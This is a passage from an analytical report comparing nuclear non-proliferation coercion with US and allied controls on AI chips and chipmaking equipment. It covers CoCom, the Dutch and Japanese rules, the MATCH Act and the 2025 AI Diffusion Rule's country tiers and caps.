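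This changed when India exploded a nuclear device in May 1974. The United States began to suggest that states outside the treaty might have trouble buying nuclear fuel and technology. Canada, which had no nuclear weapons but exported uranium and reactors, made sales conditional on ratification. Italy ratified in the spring of 1975. Its prime minister, Aldo Moro, explained that the suppliers had "unmistakably conditioned their deliveries" on this step. Japan did not ratify until June 1976, partly because Kissinger had to convince Tokyo that the earlier advice no longer applied.

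O'Mahoney's dates suggest that a Canadian threat led South Korea to ratify the treaty, rather than the American one that Drezner and other scholars credited. Canada told Seoul in a letter on 6 January 1975 that it would sell a power reactor only if South Korea ratified. Within days, South Korean diplomats at the IAEA, who had previously met any mention of the treaty with a "blank stare", were asking how its inspections worked. On 26 February, a Canadian diplomat heard that President Park Chung Hee had decided to ratify. On 7 March, a US senator introduced a resolution to hold up a loan for another South Korean reactor, and Seoul ratified on 23 April. The two threats may be hard to separate, since one historian O'Mahoney cites found that Seoul thought American concerns lay behind Canada's letter.

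These states agreed under threat, and not all of them complied. Italy and Japan kept to the treaty, though Japan also hedged by building inspected enrichment and reprocessing plants that would shorten its path to a bomb if it ever wanted one. Park's government continued a secret weapons programme for 20 months after ratifying.

The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann found in 2009 that, on average, NPT members were no more likely than other states to receive civilian nuclear help, which suggests that suppliers weren't rewarding membership under the grand bargain. But in O'Mahoney's cases, suppliers never had to cut off Italy, Japan or South Korea, because all three gave in to the threat. Data on what suppliers actually withheld therefore miss the most effective threats, as with the sanctions that Drezner studied.

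### Refusal, retreat and cheating

India rejected the treaty as discriminatory and never joined. It made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied on a promise of peaceful use, but without international inspections. India called the test a peaceful explosion. Canada suspended nuclear cooperation with India, and in 1975 seven supplier states, including the Soviet Union, began meeting in London to agree on common export rules. They became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members. The group has no inspectors or courts, and each member applies the rules through its own export licences. Since 1992 its members have generally refused to sell reactors or fuel to a non-nuclear state unless that state accepts inspections of all its nuclear material.

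States that only bought nuclear technology had no vote on these rules, so for them the rules were closer to imposed terms than the treaty was. Many complained that the suppliers were taking back the peaceful technology promised in Article IV. India had restricted access to nuclear trade for about three decades, and tested weapons again in 1998. In 2008, at American urging, the group exempted India, although it had still not signed the treaty. India could refuse and wait because it was large, had its own scientists and was gaining strategic value, but few other states could do the same.

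Signing the treaty had not stopped South Korea or Taiwan from pursuing nuclear work, but both relied on the United States for their defence and backed down when it confronted them. American officials pressed Seoul to give up a French reprocessing plant, which would have separated plutonium from used fuel, and the deal collapsed in early 1976. South Korea's weapons programme ended that December. O'Mahoney, citing earlier research, attributes this to US threats and the programme's lack of technical progress. Taiwan had ratified the treaty in 1970. It promised to stop reprocessing work in 1976, after American officials confronted it, but later resumed some of the work in secret. The United States made it shut the research reactor concerned in 1988, after a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist defected with evidence.

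Iraq, Libya and North Korea had less to lose in their relations with the United States, and all three cheated while they were members of the treaty. Iraq enriched uranium in secret, partly next to buildings that inspectors visited, and the inspectors learned how far the work had got only after the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA then drafted the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors wider access. Libya bought centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, through a smuggling network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. It gave up the programme in 2003 after the United States and its partners intercepted a shipment.

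Libya's purchases are the closest nuclear parallel to chip smuggling. A Malaysian company made some of the centrifuge parts, which travelled through Dubai. Malaysian police concluded that the company had not known what the parts were for. The smugglers could use both places even if neither government wanted Libya to have a bomb.

North Korea got furthest. Inspectors found discrepancies in its plutonium declarations, and in 1993 it announced that it would leave the treaty. It suspended that decision, negotiated, and left in January 2003, three years before its first nuclear test. Peh and Park, in *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime*, argue that this was not simply a failure, because the treaty and the IAEA exposed the cheating even though they could not stop it. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* counts North Korea's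 withdrawal as the only one in 50 years and says that no state has produced nuclear weapons while under the treaty and its inspections. That impressive record depends on counting North Korea as outside the treaty when it tested. Ford complains that governments have done almost nothing to deter the next withdrawal.

Whether a government caught cheating returns to compliance may depend on whether it can save face. Pauly (2021), in *Deniability in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, argues that because so much nuclear technology also has peaceful uses, such a government can return to compliance while denying that it ever left. A public accusation makes that retreat politically harder at home. AI chips have even more innocent uses than centrifuges, so allowing deniability might also work with a government whose officials ignored chip smuggling, though it would do little to discourage the next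 government from doing the same.

### Extra terms for the United Arab Emirates

Before American companies can export reactors or nuclear fuel to a country, its government needs a nuclear cooperation agreement with Washington, usually called a 123 agreement after a section of the US Atomic Energy Act. In its 2009 agreement, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) went further than the Non-Proliferation Treaty required and gave up enrichment and reprocessing on its territory, a condition that American officials came to call the "gold standard". In return it got access to American technology, including the technology in the reactors it later bought from South Korea. The agreement also lets the UAE ask to renegotiate if the United States gives another Middle Eastern state better terms. All four reactors were running by 2024, and the UAE has kept its promise not to enrich or reprocess.

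However, the UAE gave up little by making this promise. It had no enrichment industry, could buy fuel abroad for less than it would cost to make, and had announced in 2008 that it would forgo both technologies. The agreement turned an existing policy into a legal obligation, similar to what von Stein found with the IMF's Article VIII.

Other governments had more to give up. Jordan, which has uranium deposits, refused to give up the right to enrich. It turned to Russia for a reactor instead, but the project later failed over financing. Saudi Arabia also refused the condition for years, and Vietnam's 2014 agreement contained only a non-binding statement that the country intended to buy fuel on the market. South Korea would not accept a permanent ban when it renewed its agreement in 2015. The strictest terms have therefore never been broken partly because states that might have broken them refused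 to sign.

### What the statistics can show

*The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller, 2014) addresses this kind of selection. In the late 1970s Congress passed laws that made American sanctions against states seeking nuclear weapons much more credible. Miller compared countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000, using their economic and military dependence on the United States to measure how much they had to lose, and built a separate data set of sanctions episodes. After the laws passed, dependent states became less likely to start weapons programmes. The sanctions that the United States actually imposed mostly failed, because by then only states with little to lose were still trying. Brown University's profile of the researcher, *Nicholas Miller*, names Iran and Iraq as the states that went ahead after 1980.

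Miller's doctoral thesis (2014) uses Taiwan and Pakistan to argue that a credible threat of sanctions can halt even a nuclear programme already under way, if the state depends on the United States and had underestimated the chance of being sanctioned.

The timing makes the main result hard to interpret. The Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted its export rules in the same years that Congress passed its laws, so building a bomb became harder at the same time as it became riskier. Contributors to an H-Diplo/ISSF review forum similarly object that Miller's later book neglects supply controls and the Soviet Union's role. States that depend on the United States also tend to be on friendly terms with it and under its protection, which makes a bomb less necessary. A threat to withdraw that protection would still count as coercion, but its effect is hard to separate statistically from the effect of the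 protection itself.

Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu, in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), tested whether the treaty itself made states less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. They used each state's record of joining other treaties to estimate how inclined it was to make such commitments, and adjusted for this when comparing members with non-members. Members were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. The result suggests that a treaty can both screen its members and constrain them, as Simmons and Hopkins argued about the IMF.

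Researchers disagree about whether the treaty has reduced proliferation. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* cites a summary of earlier work by Fuhrmann and Lupu, in which only 6 of 13 statistical studies linked the treaty to less proliferation, and doubts that statistics can answer the question at all. Nearly every state has joined, and the few that never did, including India, Pakistan and Israel, make a poor control group. The result also doesn't distinguish states that joined willingly from those that joined under threat. Case histories help more with that distinction, and they suggest that a state's dependence on the leading state predicts its behaviour better than how it came to sign. Italy and Libya both ratified in 1975 under pressure from a nuclear supplier. Libya's supplier was the Soviet Union, which reportedly made ratification a condition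 of supplying a research reactor. Libya went on to cheat, even though Italy, an American ally, complied after ratifying under similar pressure.

For a threat to work, its target must also believe that complying will avoid the penalty. Miller (2019) argues that American conduct towards Iraq, Libya, North Korea and Iran has made this harder to believe. Libya's ruler gave up the country's nuclear programme in 2003, and rebels with NATO air support overthrew him in 2011. The United States left the nuclear deal with Iran in 2018 while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying.

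### Where chips differ

Several proposed AI treaties borrow the NPT's inspections and its division of states into classes, but chips are harder to control than nuclear technology. Reactors and enrichment plants are few and large, and governments own or license them. The IAEA accounts for plutonium on the scale of 8 kilograms, the amount it treats as enough for a bomb. Private companies sell AI chips by the million to other private companies, which use nearly all of them for ordinary business. Finding an undeclared enrichment plant is close to proof of a violation, but finding an undeclared rack of servers is much weaker evidence because the servers might belong to a bank.

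The two superpowers also mostly agreed on keeping the bomb from others. But China is a target of the American chip controls, and its companies want to sell abroad some of what the United States withholds. For now, China's limited chip production protects American leverage more than any shared interest does.

Chips also become obsolete within a few years, which gives their supplier continuing leverage, whereas a reactor can run for 60 years and plutonium remains usable for far longer. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) found that reactors create similar leverage, because they attract monitoring and leave their owners more exposed to sanctions. But American officials had years to discover the South Korean and Taiwanese weapons programmes and apply pressure, while a company can train a model on smuggled chips in a few months and keep the model after the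 chips are gone.

Finally, customers can use AI chips remotely, and uranium enrichment has no equivalent. A state that wanted bomb material had to build a plant or move the material, and inspectors could look for both. A data centre can keep every chip where the supplier delivered it and still rent computing power over the internet to a customer whom the terms exclude. Inspectors who counted the hardware would find nothing missing. They would also need to know who the customers were and what they ran, which companies and governments have good reasons to keep private.

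## Allied controls on chipmaking equipment, from the Cold War committee to Japan and the Netherlands

In the nuclear cases, the weaker state usually wanted something that only the leading states and their partners could sell. With chipmaking machines, the leading state also depends on weaker ones. The United States can't keep the best machines from China by itself, because a Dutch company and several Japanese ones make many of them. It had a similar problem in the Cold War, when its allies could sell the Soviet Union much of what American companies could not.

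### The committee in Paris

From 1950 to 1994, the United States and its allies coordinated their controls on trade with communist countries through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. It had no treaty and met in secret in Paris. By the end, its 17 members were Japan, Australia and every NATO country except Iceland. They agreed on lists of restricted goods, and each government then licensed its own exporters. Sales of the most sensitive items required every other member's approval. Decisions needed consensus, so no government had to accept a restriction it opposed.

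Michael Mastanduno's history of the committee, *Economic Containment* (1992), describes a long argument over how much to restrict. American officials often wanted to weaken the Soviet economy as a whole, while the Europeans wanted to withhold only goods with a clear military use. In 1951 Congress threatened to end aid to any country that shipped strategic goods to the Soviet bloc, but presidents kept granting exceptions. The Europeans secured much shorter lists in 1954. In 1957 Britain announced it would stop applying the stricter limits on trade with China, and other members followed. In Mastanduno's account, cooperation held up best when the United States asked for a narrow embargo and followed it too, but in the 1970s it asked for more exceptions than any other member.

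American officials could also act outside the committee. Anyone abroad reselling certain American goods or parts needed a US re-export licence, even in an allied country. In 1982 President Reagan stretched this power to try to stop a gas pipeline from Siberia to Western Europe. He banned European companies from supplying equipment made with American-licensed technology, although CoCom did not restrict that equipment. The British, French, Italian and West German governments backed their companies, and some formally ordered them to deliver. The US government cut several of the companies off from American goods, but Reagan lifted the ban after about five months.

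Sweden, Austria and Switzerland stayed out of CoCom because they were neutral, but their industries needed American components. Switzerland quietly agreed with Washington in 1951 to block some sensitive exports to the Soviet bloc and hold others at their usual volume. American pressure increased in the 1980s. The Swedish company Datasaab had used restricted American parts in an air traffic control system for the Soviet Union, and in 1984 it agreed to pay a US fine of about $3 million. Around that time Austria and Sweden passed laws controlling re-exports. In 1985 Congress let the US government offer easier licensing to countries outside CoCom that adopted comparable controls, and all three neutrals eventually got some of these benefits. They had little say over CoCom's control lists, but could present the controls as national policy.

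The most famous breach of CoCom's controls involved companies from two member states, Japan and Norway. In 1982 and 1983 Toshiba Machine delivered four large milling machines to a Leningrad shipyard that could use them to shape quieter submarine propellers. Kongsberg, an arms company owned by the Norwegian state, supplied the computer controls. Toshiba Machine had told Japanese officials that the equipment was a simpler model that it could legally export. An employee of a trading company involved in the deal wrote to CoCom about the sale in 1985, but the Japanese authorities at first found nothing wrong.

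The case became a scandal in 1987, and members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol. Japan raised the penalties for illegal exports and hired more inspectors, and Congress passed sanctions against both companies in 1988. Although Japan had agreed to the rules and had a vote on every change, its officials had not checked what a trusted manufacturer told them.

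### American controls that the other suppliers did not share

Making an advanced chip takes hundreds of steps. *Lithography* machines print the circuit pattern with light, and other machines deposit thin layers of material, etch them away and inspect the result. American companies are strong in all of these steps except lithography. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of machines that use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), and it dominates the market for the best older type, which uses deep ultraviolet light (DUV) with a film of water under the lens. In Japan, Nikon also makes these *immersion* machines, and Tokyo Electron sells deposition and etching tools.

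The Netherlands had already restricted one of these products in 2019, when it did not renew an expired licence to ship an EUV machine to China. *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an opinion piece by Amuse on X, attributes the decision to pressure from Mike Pompeo, then US secretary of state, and to an American intelligence assessment shown to the Dutch. The machine contained too little American technology for Washington to block the sale by law.

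In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of both AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China without waiting for its allies. It also required Americans to get a licence to help Chinese factories make advanced chips, so American toolmakers pulled engineers out of those factories. The new foreign direct product rules covered advanced chips and supercomputers but not chipmaking tools. ASML and Tokyo Electron could therefore keep selling machines with little American content, while their American competitors lost business.

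Suppose Chinese factories want 100 machines a year, 40 from American companies and 60 from allied ones. A complete American ban would block at most 40, and fewer if allied companies sold replacements. A rule that stopped only half of all sales would block 50 if every supplier's government applied it. In lithography, an American ban alone would block almost nothing. The need for allied cooperation gave Dutch and Japanese officials leverage, although ASML's dependence on American parts limited it.

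### What Japan and the Netherlands adopted

In January 2023, American, Japanese and Dutch officials reached an understanding in Washington. Their governments never published a text, so outsiders can compare later conduct only with the national rules that followed, which may be weaker or stronger than what the governments promised. The Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, had already said that the Netherlands would not copy the American measures one to one.

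| | United States, October 2022 | Japan, July 2023 | Netherlands, September 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Specified tools, plus any controlled item for a Chinese factory making advanced chips | 23 types of tool | Newer immersion lithography and some deposition tools |
| Destinations | China | All countries, with easier licensing for 42 partners | All countries outside the European Union |
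| Usual decision | Denial for Chinese-owned advanced factories | Case by case | Case by case |
| Citizens' work at advanced Chinese factories | Needs a licence | No similar rule | No similar rule |

Neither ally named China in its rule, which made the measures easier to defend in Beijing. Countrywide rules like theirs are harder to evade than rules aimed at particular factories, because a front company can't avoid them by giving a false address within China, but they covered fewer machines. The Dutch rule left out two older immersion models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, which factories can still use to make fairly advanced chips by printing a layer in several passes. The Dutch government also licensed shipments of newly restricted models until the end of 2023, then revoked part of that permission shortly before it expired.

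US officials closed the gap in October 2023 by requiring US licences to ship those two models to advanced Chinese factories. The requirement would lapse if the exporting country controlled the machines itself. The Netherlands did so in September 2024, and ASML announced that it would apply to The Hague instead of Washington for licences for both models. A second Dutch extension, to some measuring and inspection equipment, took effect in April 2025.

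That sequence was partly negotiation and partly threat. The Dutch government regained its authority by adopting most of what the United States wanted, much as the neutrals had in the 1980s.

In December 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security applied the same method to a much wider range of equipment. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended US control to foreign tools that were made with American technology or contained a chip that was. Almost every modern machine contains such a chip. The rule exempted exports from listed countries, and from any other country with equivalent controls, unless the exporter's ultimate parent was based in Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China.

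BIS explained that the listed governments belonged to multilateral export control groups and had the authority to control the key tools. They did not have to show that they used this authority as strictly as the United States. Japan and the Netherlands were on the list, but South Korea was not. Exporters in the listed countries were exempt from most, but not all, of the new licence requirements for tools going to certain blacklisted Chinese factories.

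### What the companies went on selling

ASML's business with China grew after the controls began. The shares up to 2024 come from its annual reports, and the last two come from Zhang (2026), *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*.

| Year | China's share of ASML's net sales |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 14% |
| 2023 | 26% |
| 2024 | 36% |
| 2025 | 29% |
| 2026 (company's expectation) | about 20% |

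China's share of Tokyo Electron's sales rose similarly, from about a quarter in the year to March 2023 to over 40% in the next. Most of these sales were of machines that the rules allowed, so few look like evasion. In 2023 ASML was also working through old Chinese orders while customers elsewhere postponed theirs. Even so, Chinese chipmakers used the delay to stock up. In August 2023, before the Dutch rule took effect, Huawei released a phone with an advanced chip that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC had made without EUV machines.

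American toolmakers' sales to China grew nearly as much under stricter rules, so soft allied rules alone don't explain the growth. China's share of sales at Lam Research, which makes etching tools, rose from 26% in its 2023 financial year to 42% in the next. At Applied Materials, it rose from 27% to 37%. All three governments still allowed sales of equipment for ordinary chips, and China was building many factories to make them. The shares are therefore poor evidence of how well the Dutch and Japanese enforced their rules. The types of machine sold and the factories that received them would be better evidence, but companies don't publish that in detail.

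The rules differ more clearly on servicing. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, Dutch and Japanese companies are still allowed to maintain machines in Chinese factories that make advanced chips, including models they can no longer sell there, while American companies are not. Chip factories need constant servicing, and ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at their customers' sites to calibrate machines and replace parts. This work can bring in up to a quarter of a toolmaker's income. US officials had been asking the allies to limit it since at least early 2024.

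Some experts cited by ChinaTalk think imported chipmaking machines in China would stop working within a year without the manufacturers' servicing and parts. ChinaTalk is more doubtful, because most of the service engineers are Chinese and could take jobs with the factories. Replacement parts would be harder to get, especially for lithography, though Chinese companies and unauthorised suppliers could provide some of them. A servicing ban would probably hurt the factories without closing them.

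### Congress sets a deadline

In April 2026 members of both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act. Its Senate sponsors complained that American controls on chipmaking equipment were stronger than those of close allies (Senate Democrats, *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*). The bill as introduced would have banned sales of DUV lithography systems to all of China, restricted five Chinese companies by name and given allies 150 days to adopt equivalent controls (Tom's Hardware, *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*).

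The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised text later that month. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) sets out these steps:

1. Within 90 days, US agencies identify "chokepoint" equipment that China cannot make in volume at comparable quality, and the Chinese factories that make advanced chips.
2. US officials ask allied suppliers to restrict that equipment throughout China, to presume denial of any controlled item for those factories, and to require licences for servicing.
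3. After 240 days, or up to 300 with a waiver, the agencies must either certify that every allied supplier has done so or list those that have not.
4. The Commerce Department then applies American controls to the listed countries' exports, and to servicing at the factories.

The bill would extend American controls to any foreign tool that contains controlled American content or a chip presumably made using American technology. An ally that later adopted the controls could be exempted. But if US officials found that it had weakened them, even through lenient licensing, they would have to reimpose the American rules within 60 days. The December 2024 exemption relied on listed governments to use their own authority, whereas the bill would make exemption depend on whether their controls had "the same practical effect" as American ones. It would also forbid officials to use the waiver to accept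 weaker controls.

Amuse on X objects that an ally might offer something Congress hadn't thought of, and the president could not accept it as a substitute. The bill does direct officials to consider what further incentives would persuade allies, and ChinaTalk finds that the Senate version puts more emphasis on such incentives than the House version. Even so, a government that matched American rules only to meet the deadline would be agreeing under threat.

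The Senate added the bill to its version of the annual defence authorisation act, which Congress usually passes in December. The Senate version allows 150 days, with a conditional extension of up to 90 days. As of early December, the two chambers had not agreed a final text. The Trump administration had given technical advice on the bill without endorsing it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

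**The Netherlands** has openly fought the MATCH Act. Its prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the US bill "extremely unwise" at a joint appearance with President Macron of France (The Hague Insider, *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten calls US MATCH Act chip restrictions 'extremely unwise'*, 2 December 2026). Jetten plans to raise it with President Trump at the G20 summit in mid-December. Zhang reports that the foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, told journalists during a visit to Beijing that the Dutch aimed to stop the bill from passing. The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the bill would cover technology that cannot make AI chips, and that the government would try to keep it from taking effect even if Congress adopted it (Xinhua, *The Netherlands to do everything in its power to block MATCH Act*, 2026).

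Money is part of the reason, since the bill could put up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). Dutch politicians also see a double standard, because Washington wants to stop European machines from reaching China while letting some American companies sell AI chips there. Freedom Bunker's *America’s China Chip Crackdown Pits US Security Hawks Against Dutch Tech Giant* (2026) quotes the Dutch lawmaker Bart Groothuis making this complaint and reports that Germany also objects to the bill. Mastanduno found the same resentment in CoCom when the United States sought exceptions for its own exporters.

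Japan has about as much reason to worry as the Netherlands, because Tokyo Electron, Nikon and Canon would face the same rules as ASML, as 葉 (2026) points out in *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*. But the loudest public opposition has come from European governments and the European Commission. Japan relies on American forces for its defence and is more exposed than the Netherlands to Chinese pressure, so its officials may prefer to argue in private. China has also prepared to retaliate against governments and companies that follow such foreign rules. Capstone's *The US’ Unprecedented Threat to Foreign Semiconductor Firms* cites a recent order from China's State Council authorising countermeasures.

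**South Korea** is in a weaker position, because its largest chipmakers own factories in China and need American permission to equip them.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), a June version of the bill, exempts equipment exports to existing Chinese plants that foreign companies own and run. This should help Samsung's plant in Xi'an and SK hynix's plants in Wuxi and Dalian. However, The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang's potential exit casts shadow over Korea's AI road map* (2026) notes that the exemption may not cover repairs and software updates. The U.S. Commerce Department is already delaying permits for American equipment that SK hynix wants for Dalian, even though South Korea has joined Pax Silica, the American supply-chain group. Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. push to tighten chip restrictions on China* reports that Seoul is working behind the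 scenes to free the shipments but has taken no concrete steps over the bill.

### Durable, or weak and late?

Supporters of the bill think the allies have moved slowly because they faced no consequences for delay. Foundation for American Innovation's *The MATCH Act Is the Missing Piece* argues that a legal deadline would make the American threat credible and end the allies' complacency. The dates support the complaint about delay. Japan's rule took effect nine months after the American one, and the first Dutch rule followed after almost eleven months. The two older ASML models stayed outside Dutch controls for nearly two years, and servicing continues after four years.

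Both countries have nevertheless kept their controls through more than one change of prime minister since 2023, and the Netherlands has extended its own twice. There is no public case of either government arranging or knowingly permitting a breach. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* describes both countries' steps as significant and often discreet, partly a response to American pressure and partly designed to limit Chinese retaliation. Some of what looks like weakness to Washington may therefore be necessary to keep the rules in place.

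Downs and colleagues would reply that shallow rules are easy to keep, and they would be partly right. The Dutch and Japanese companies kept most of their Chinese business, so their governments had little reason to cheat. But the rules did block some sales. ASML has never delivered an EUV machine to China, and it gave up sales of its best immersion machines there. Without outside pressure, the Dutch government would probably have allowed at least some of those sales.

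It is harder to credit negotiation alone, because the Netherlands took over licensing of the older models only after the United States had claimed control of them. The December 2024 exemption likewise gave governments a reason to keep their own controls. Japan and the Netherlands are also rich American allies with few reasons to arm China, so they might have cooperated under other terms. The best comparison is between the Dutch responses in 2024 and 2026. The Dutch government tightened its rules in 2024 when Washington offered to defer to them, and promised to resist in 2026 when Congress threatened to override them. The bill in Congress is not yet law, so the comparison shows a difference in how the Dutch protested but not in whether they complied.

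ASML might well obey the American rules even if the Dutch government fought them, because it buys essential parts in the United States, including light sources from its subsidiary in San Diego. After the United States restored sanctions on Iran in 2018, many large European companies left Iran even though EU law forbade them to comply. In the pipeline dispute of 1982, companies in Europe defied American controls, but they had formal orders from their governments and depended less on American suppliers than ASML does. Smaller makers of parts would be harder to monitor. To find out what they ship, American officials would want help from Dutch customs and licensing officers, whose government would be trying to block the American rules.

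## The US rule of January 2025 that capped chips for most countries

In January 2025 the United States capped how many AI chips most countries could import, without first agreeing the caps with them. The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, better known as the AI Diffusion Rule, is the clearest example of imposed terms in the chip trade. Most states only buy AI chips, so they have much less to bargain with than the Dutch government, which could bargain over chipmaking machines because a Dutch company makes them. BIS issued the rule a week before President Biden left office and gave companies until 15 May 2025 to comply. The Trump administration abandoned it two days before that deadline.

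### Three tiers and a cap

The rule (BIS, 2025) required a licence to send the most advanced AI chips anywhere in the world. How easily a buyer could get a licence, or avoid needing one, depended on the country, and commentators soon described three tiers of countries.

| Tier | Countries | Terms for advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The United States and 18 partners: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan | No cap, and no licence for local companies that certify they will not pass the chips on without permission |
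| 2 | Every country not in the other two tiers | Approval presumed up to a national cap, then denial |
| 3 | Macau and the countries in group D:5, including China, Russia and Iran | Denial presumed |

Each tier-2 country could import chips totaling 790 million TPP over the three years from 2025 to 2027. At about 16,000 TPP per H100, the cap came to roughly 49,400 H100s, which officials rounded to 50,000. BIS set the cap in computing power, so a chip twice as fast used twice as much of the allowance. At the current pace, newly sold AI computing capacity grows sixteenfold in three years, so a fixed cap would have been much tighter in 2027 than in 2025.

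Any buyer outside tier 3 could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence, and these small orders did not count towards a country's cap. A country could also double its cap if its government gave the United States certain assurances. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes these as arrangements that would align a country's export controls, clean energy and technology security with those of the United States. When BIS published the rule, its list of countries that had given such assurances was empty.

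### What Poland could have bought

Poland was in tier 2, and its allowance shows how much room the caps left.

| Route | Limit in TPP | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| National cap, 2025–27 | 790 million | 49,400 |
| National cap with government assurances | 1,580 million | 98,800 |
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| One approved company in one country, by 2027 | 5,064 million | 316,500 |

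Poland had about 5,000 advanced chips running when the rule came out, mostly in universities and research centres, according to *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits*, an analysis by Wójtowicz and Zaręba (2025) for the Polish Institute of International Affairs. They put this at 10% of the cap, but Poland had used even less of it because BIS did not count chips exported before 2025.

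If five Polish universities had each bought the full small-order allowance every year, they would have added about 25,000 chips over three years. With the national cap and its existing stock, Poland could have reached about 80,000 chips, sixteen times what it had, without signing any agreement. Wójtowicz and Zaręba thought 50,000 chips would probably be enough to train an effective generative model, but that companies limited to that number could not create leading models in the long term.

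They also asked whether US officials could stop people from setting up fictitious companies to place small orders. BIS applied the limit on these orders to the ultimate parent company, so ordinary subsidiaries would have had to share one allowance. But thirty shell companies with concealed owners could together have imported as much in one year as the national cap allowed in three.

### Larger allowances for approved companies

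Companies could import far more chips than the national caps allowed if BIS approved them as trusted data centre operators. Chips imported under this approval did not count towards the host country's allocation, as BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains.

BIS offered *universal* status to companies based in tier 1. This status let them build data centres in tier-2 countries as long as they kept at most 25% of their AI computing power outside tier 1 and at most 7% in any single country there. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. For a large cloud company, 7% could mean hundreds of thousands of chips. A tier-2 country could therefore host many more chips than its cap allowed by letting American companies own them, though it would have less control over them.

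*National* status was open to companies from any country outside tier 3. Each grant covered one country and allowed up to 316,500 H100s there by 2027. Applicants had to show BIS a list of current and potential customers and explain how they would prove that the chips had not left the country, for example by timing signals to nearby servers. Operators with either status had to screen staff, report their chips twice a year and remove advanced Chinese chips and networking equipment from their supply chains.

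BIS's guidelines also made a company's national status conditional on an arrangement between the host government and Washington, although another passage in the rule says only that officials "may" seek assurances first. If the stricter version had applied, it would have given governments a stronger reason to sign than the doubled cap did, because one approved local company could have imported more than six times as many chips as the original cap allowed.

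### The control on model weights

BIS also restricted the weights of the most powerful closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* gives the threshold as 10^26 training operations. Sending such weights abroad would require a licence, which BIS would by default refuse if the recipient was based outside tier 1. BIS used the foreign direct product rule to claim the same control over weights that foreign developers trained on US-controlled chips.

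The rule exempted published weights. It also exempted any closed model trained with less computing power than developers would need to match the best published one, so each stronger open-weight release could free some closed models from control. Foreign customers could still use controlled models over the internet. The rule mainly restricted where companies could train those models and store their weights.

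### How governments responded

The White House said the rule followed ten months of discussions with companies, members of Congress and foreign partners. In a written reply to parliament on 9 March, Poland's deputy digital affairs minister, Dariusz Standerski, said his ministry knew of no consultation with Poland and called the country's place in tier 2 incomprehensible and unacceptable (Standerski 2025). The minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, said the tier 2 placement showed that the US administration did not understand it had a loyal ally, according to PAP's *Poland seeks clarity on US AI chip export restrictions*.

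**Poland** protested through official channels. On 14 January, US embassy staff met Polish officials but could not say why Poland had been left out of the first tier. Two days later, at a meeting with a State Department envoy, the American side suggested it might review the decision but gave no details. Poland held the rotating presidency of the EU's Council at the time and used it to press for a common European response. It also consulted American companies at the World Economic Forum in Davos.

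Yet Standerski told Polish radio that the cap would not stop AI development in Poland in 2025 or 2026 but would be a problem in the long term (Notes from Poland (2025)). Poland's protest was at least as much about status and future investment as about chips that Polish buyers wanted at the time.

**The European Union** had ten members in tier 1 and seventeen in tier 2, including all thirteen that had joined since 2004. The foreign ministers of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania warned of artificial divisions in the EU's single market (Lithuanian Foreign Ministry, *Joint Statement of the Foreign Affairs Ministers of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania*). On the day the rule came out, European Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen and trade commissioner Maroš Šefčovič objected that the EU was "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk" (*Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna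 Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič*).

The single market would also have made the caps awkward to enforce. A German company might have needed American permission to sell its servers to a Polish one, but customs officers don't check goods moving between the two countries. US officials would have had to rely on companies' paperwork or ask EU governments to police a division that the EU opposed.

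**Switzerland** lobbied the US for full access to chips. Its economics minister, Guy Parmelin, said the rule's categories were hard to understand and wondered whether they were meant to protect security or to slow Swiss development (Swissinfo). The government's economic secretariat began talks with US authorities and hired the American law firm Akin Gump to help, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland hires US lobby firm to secure access to AI chips*.

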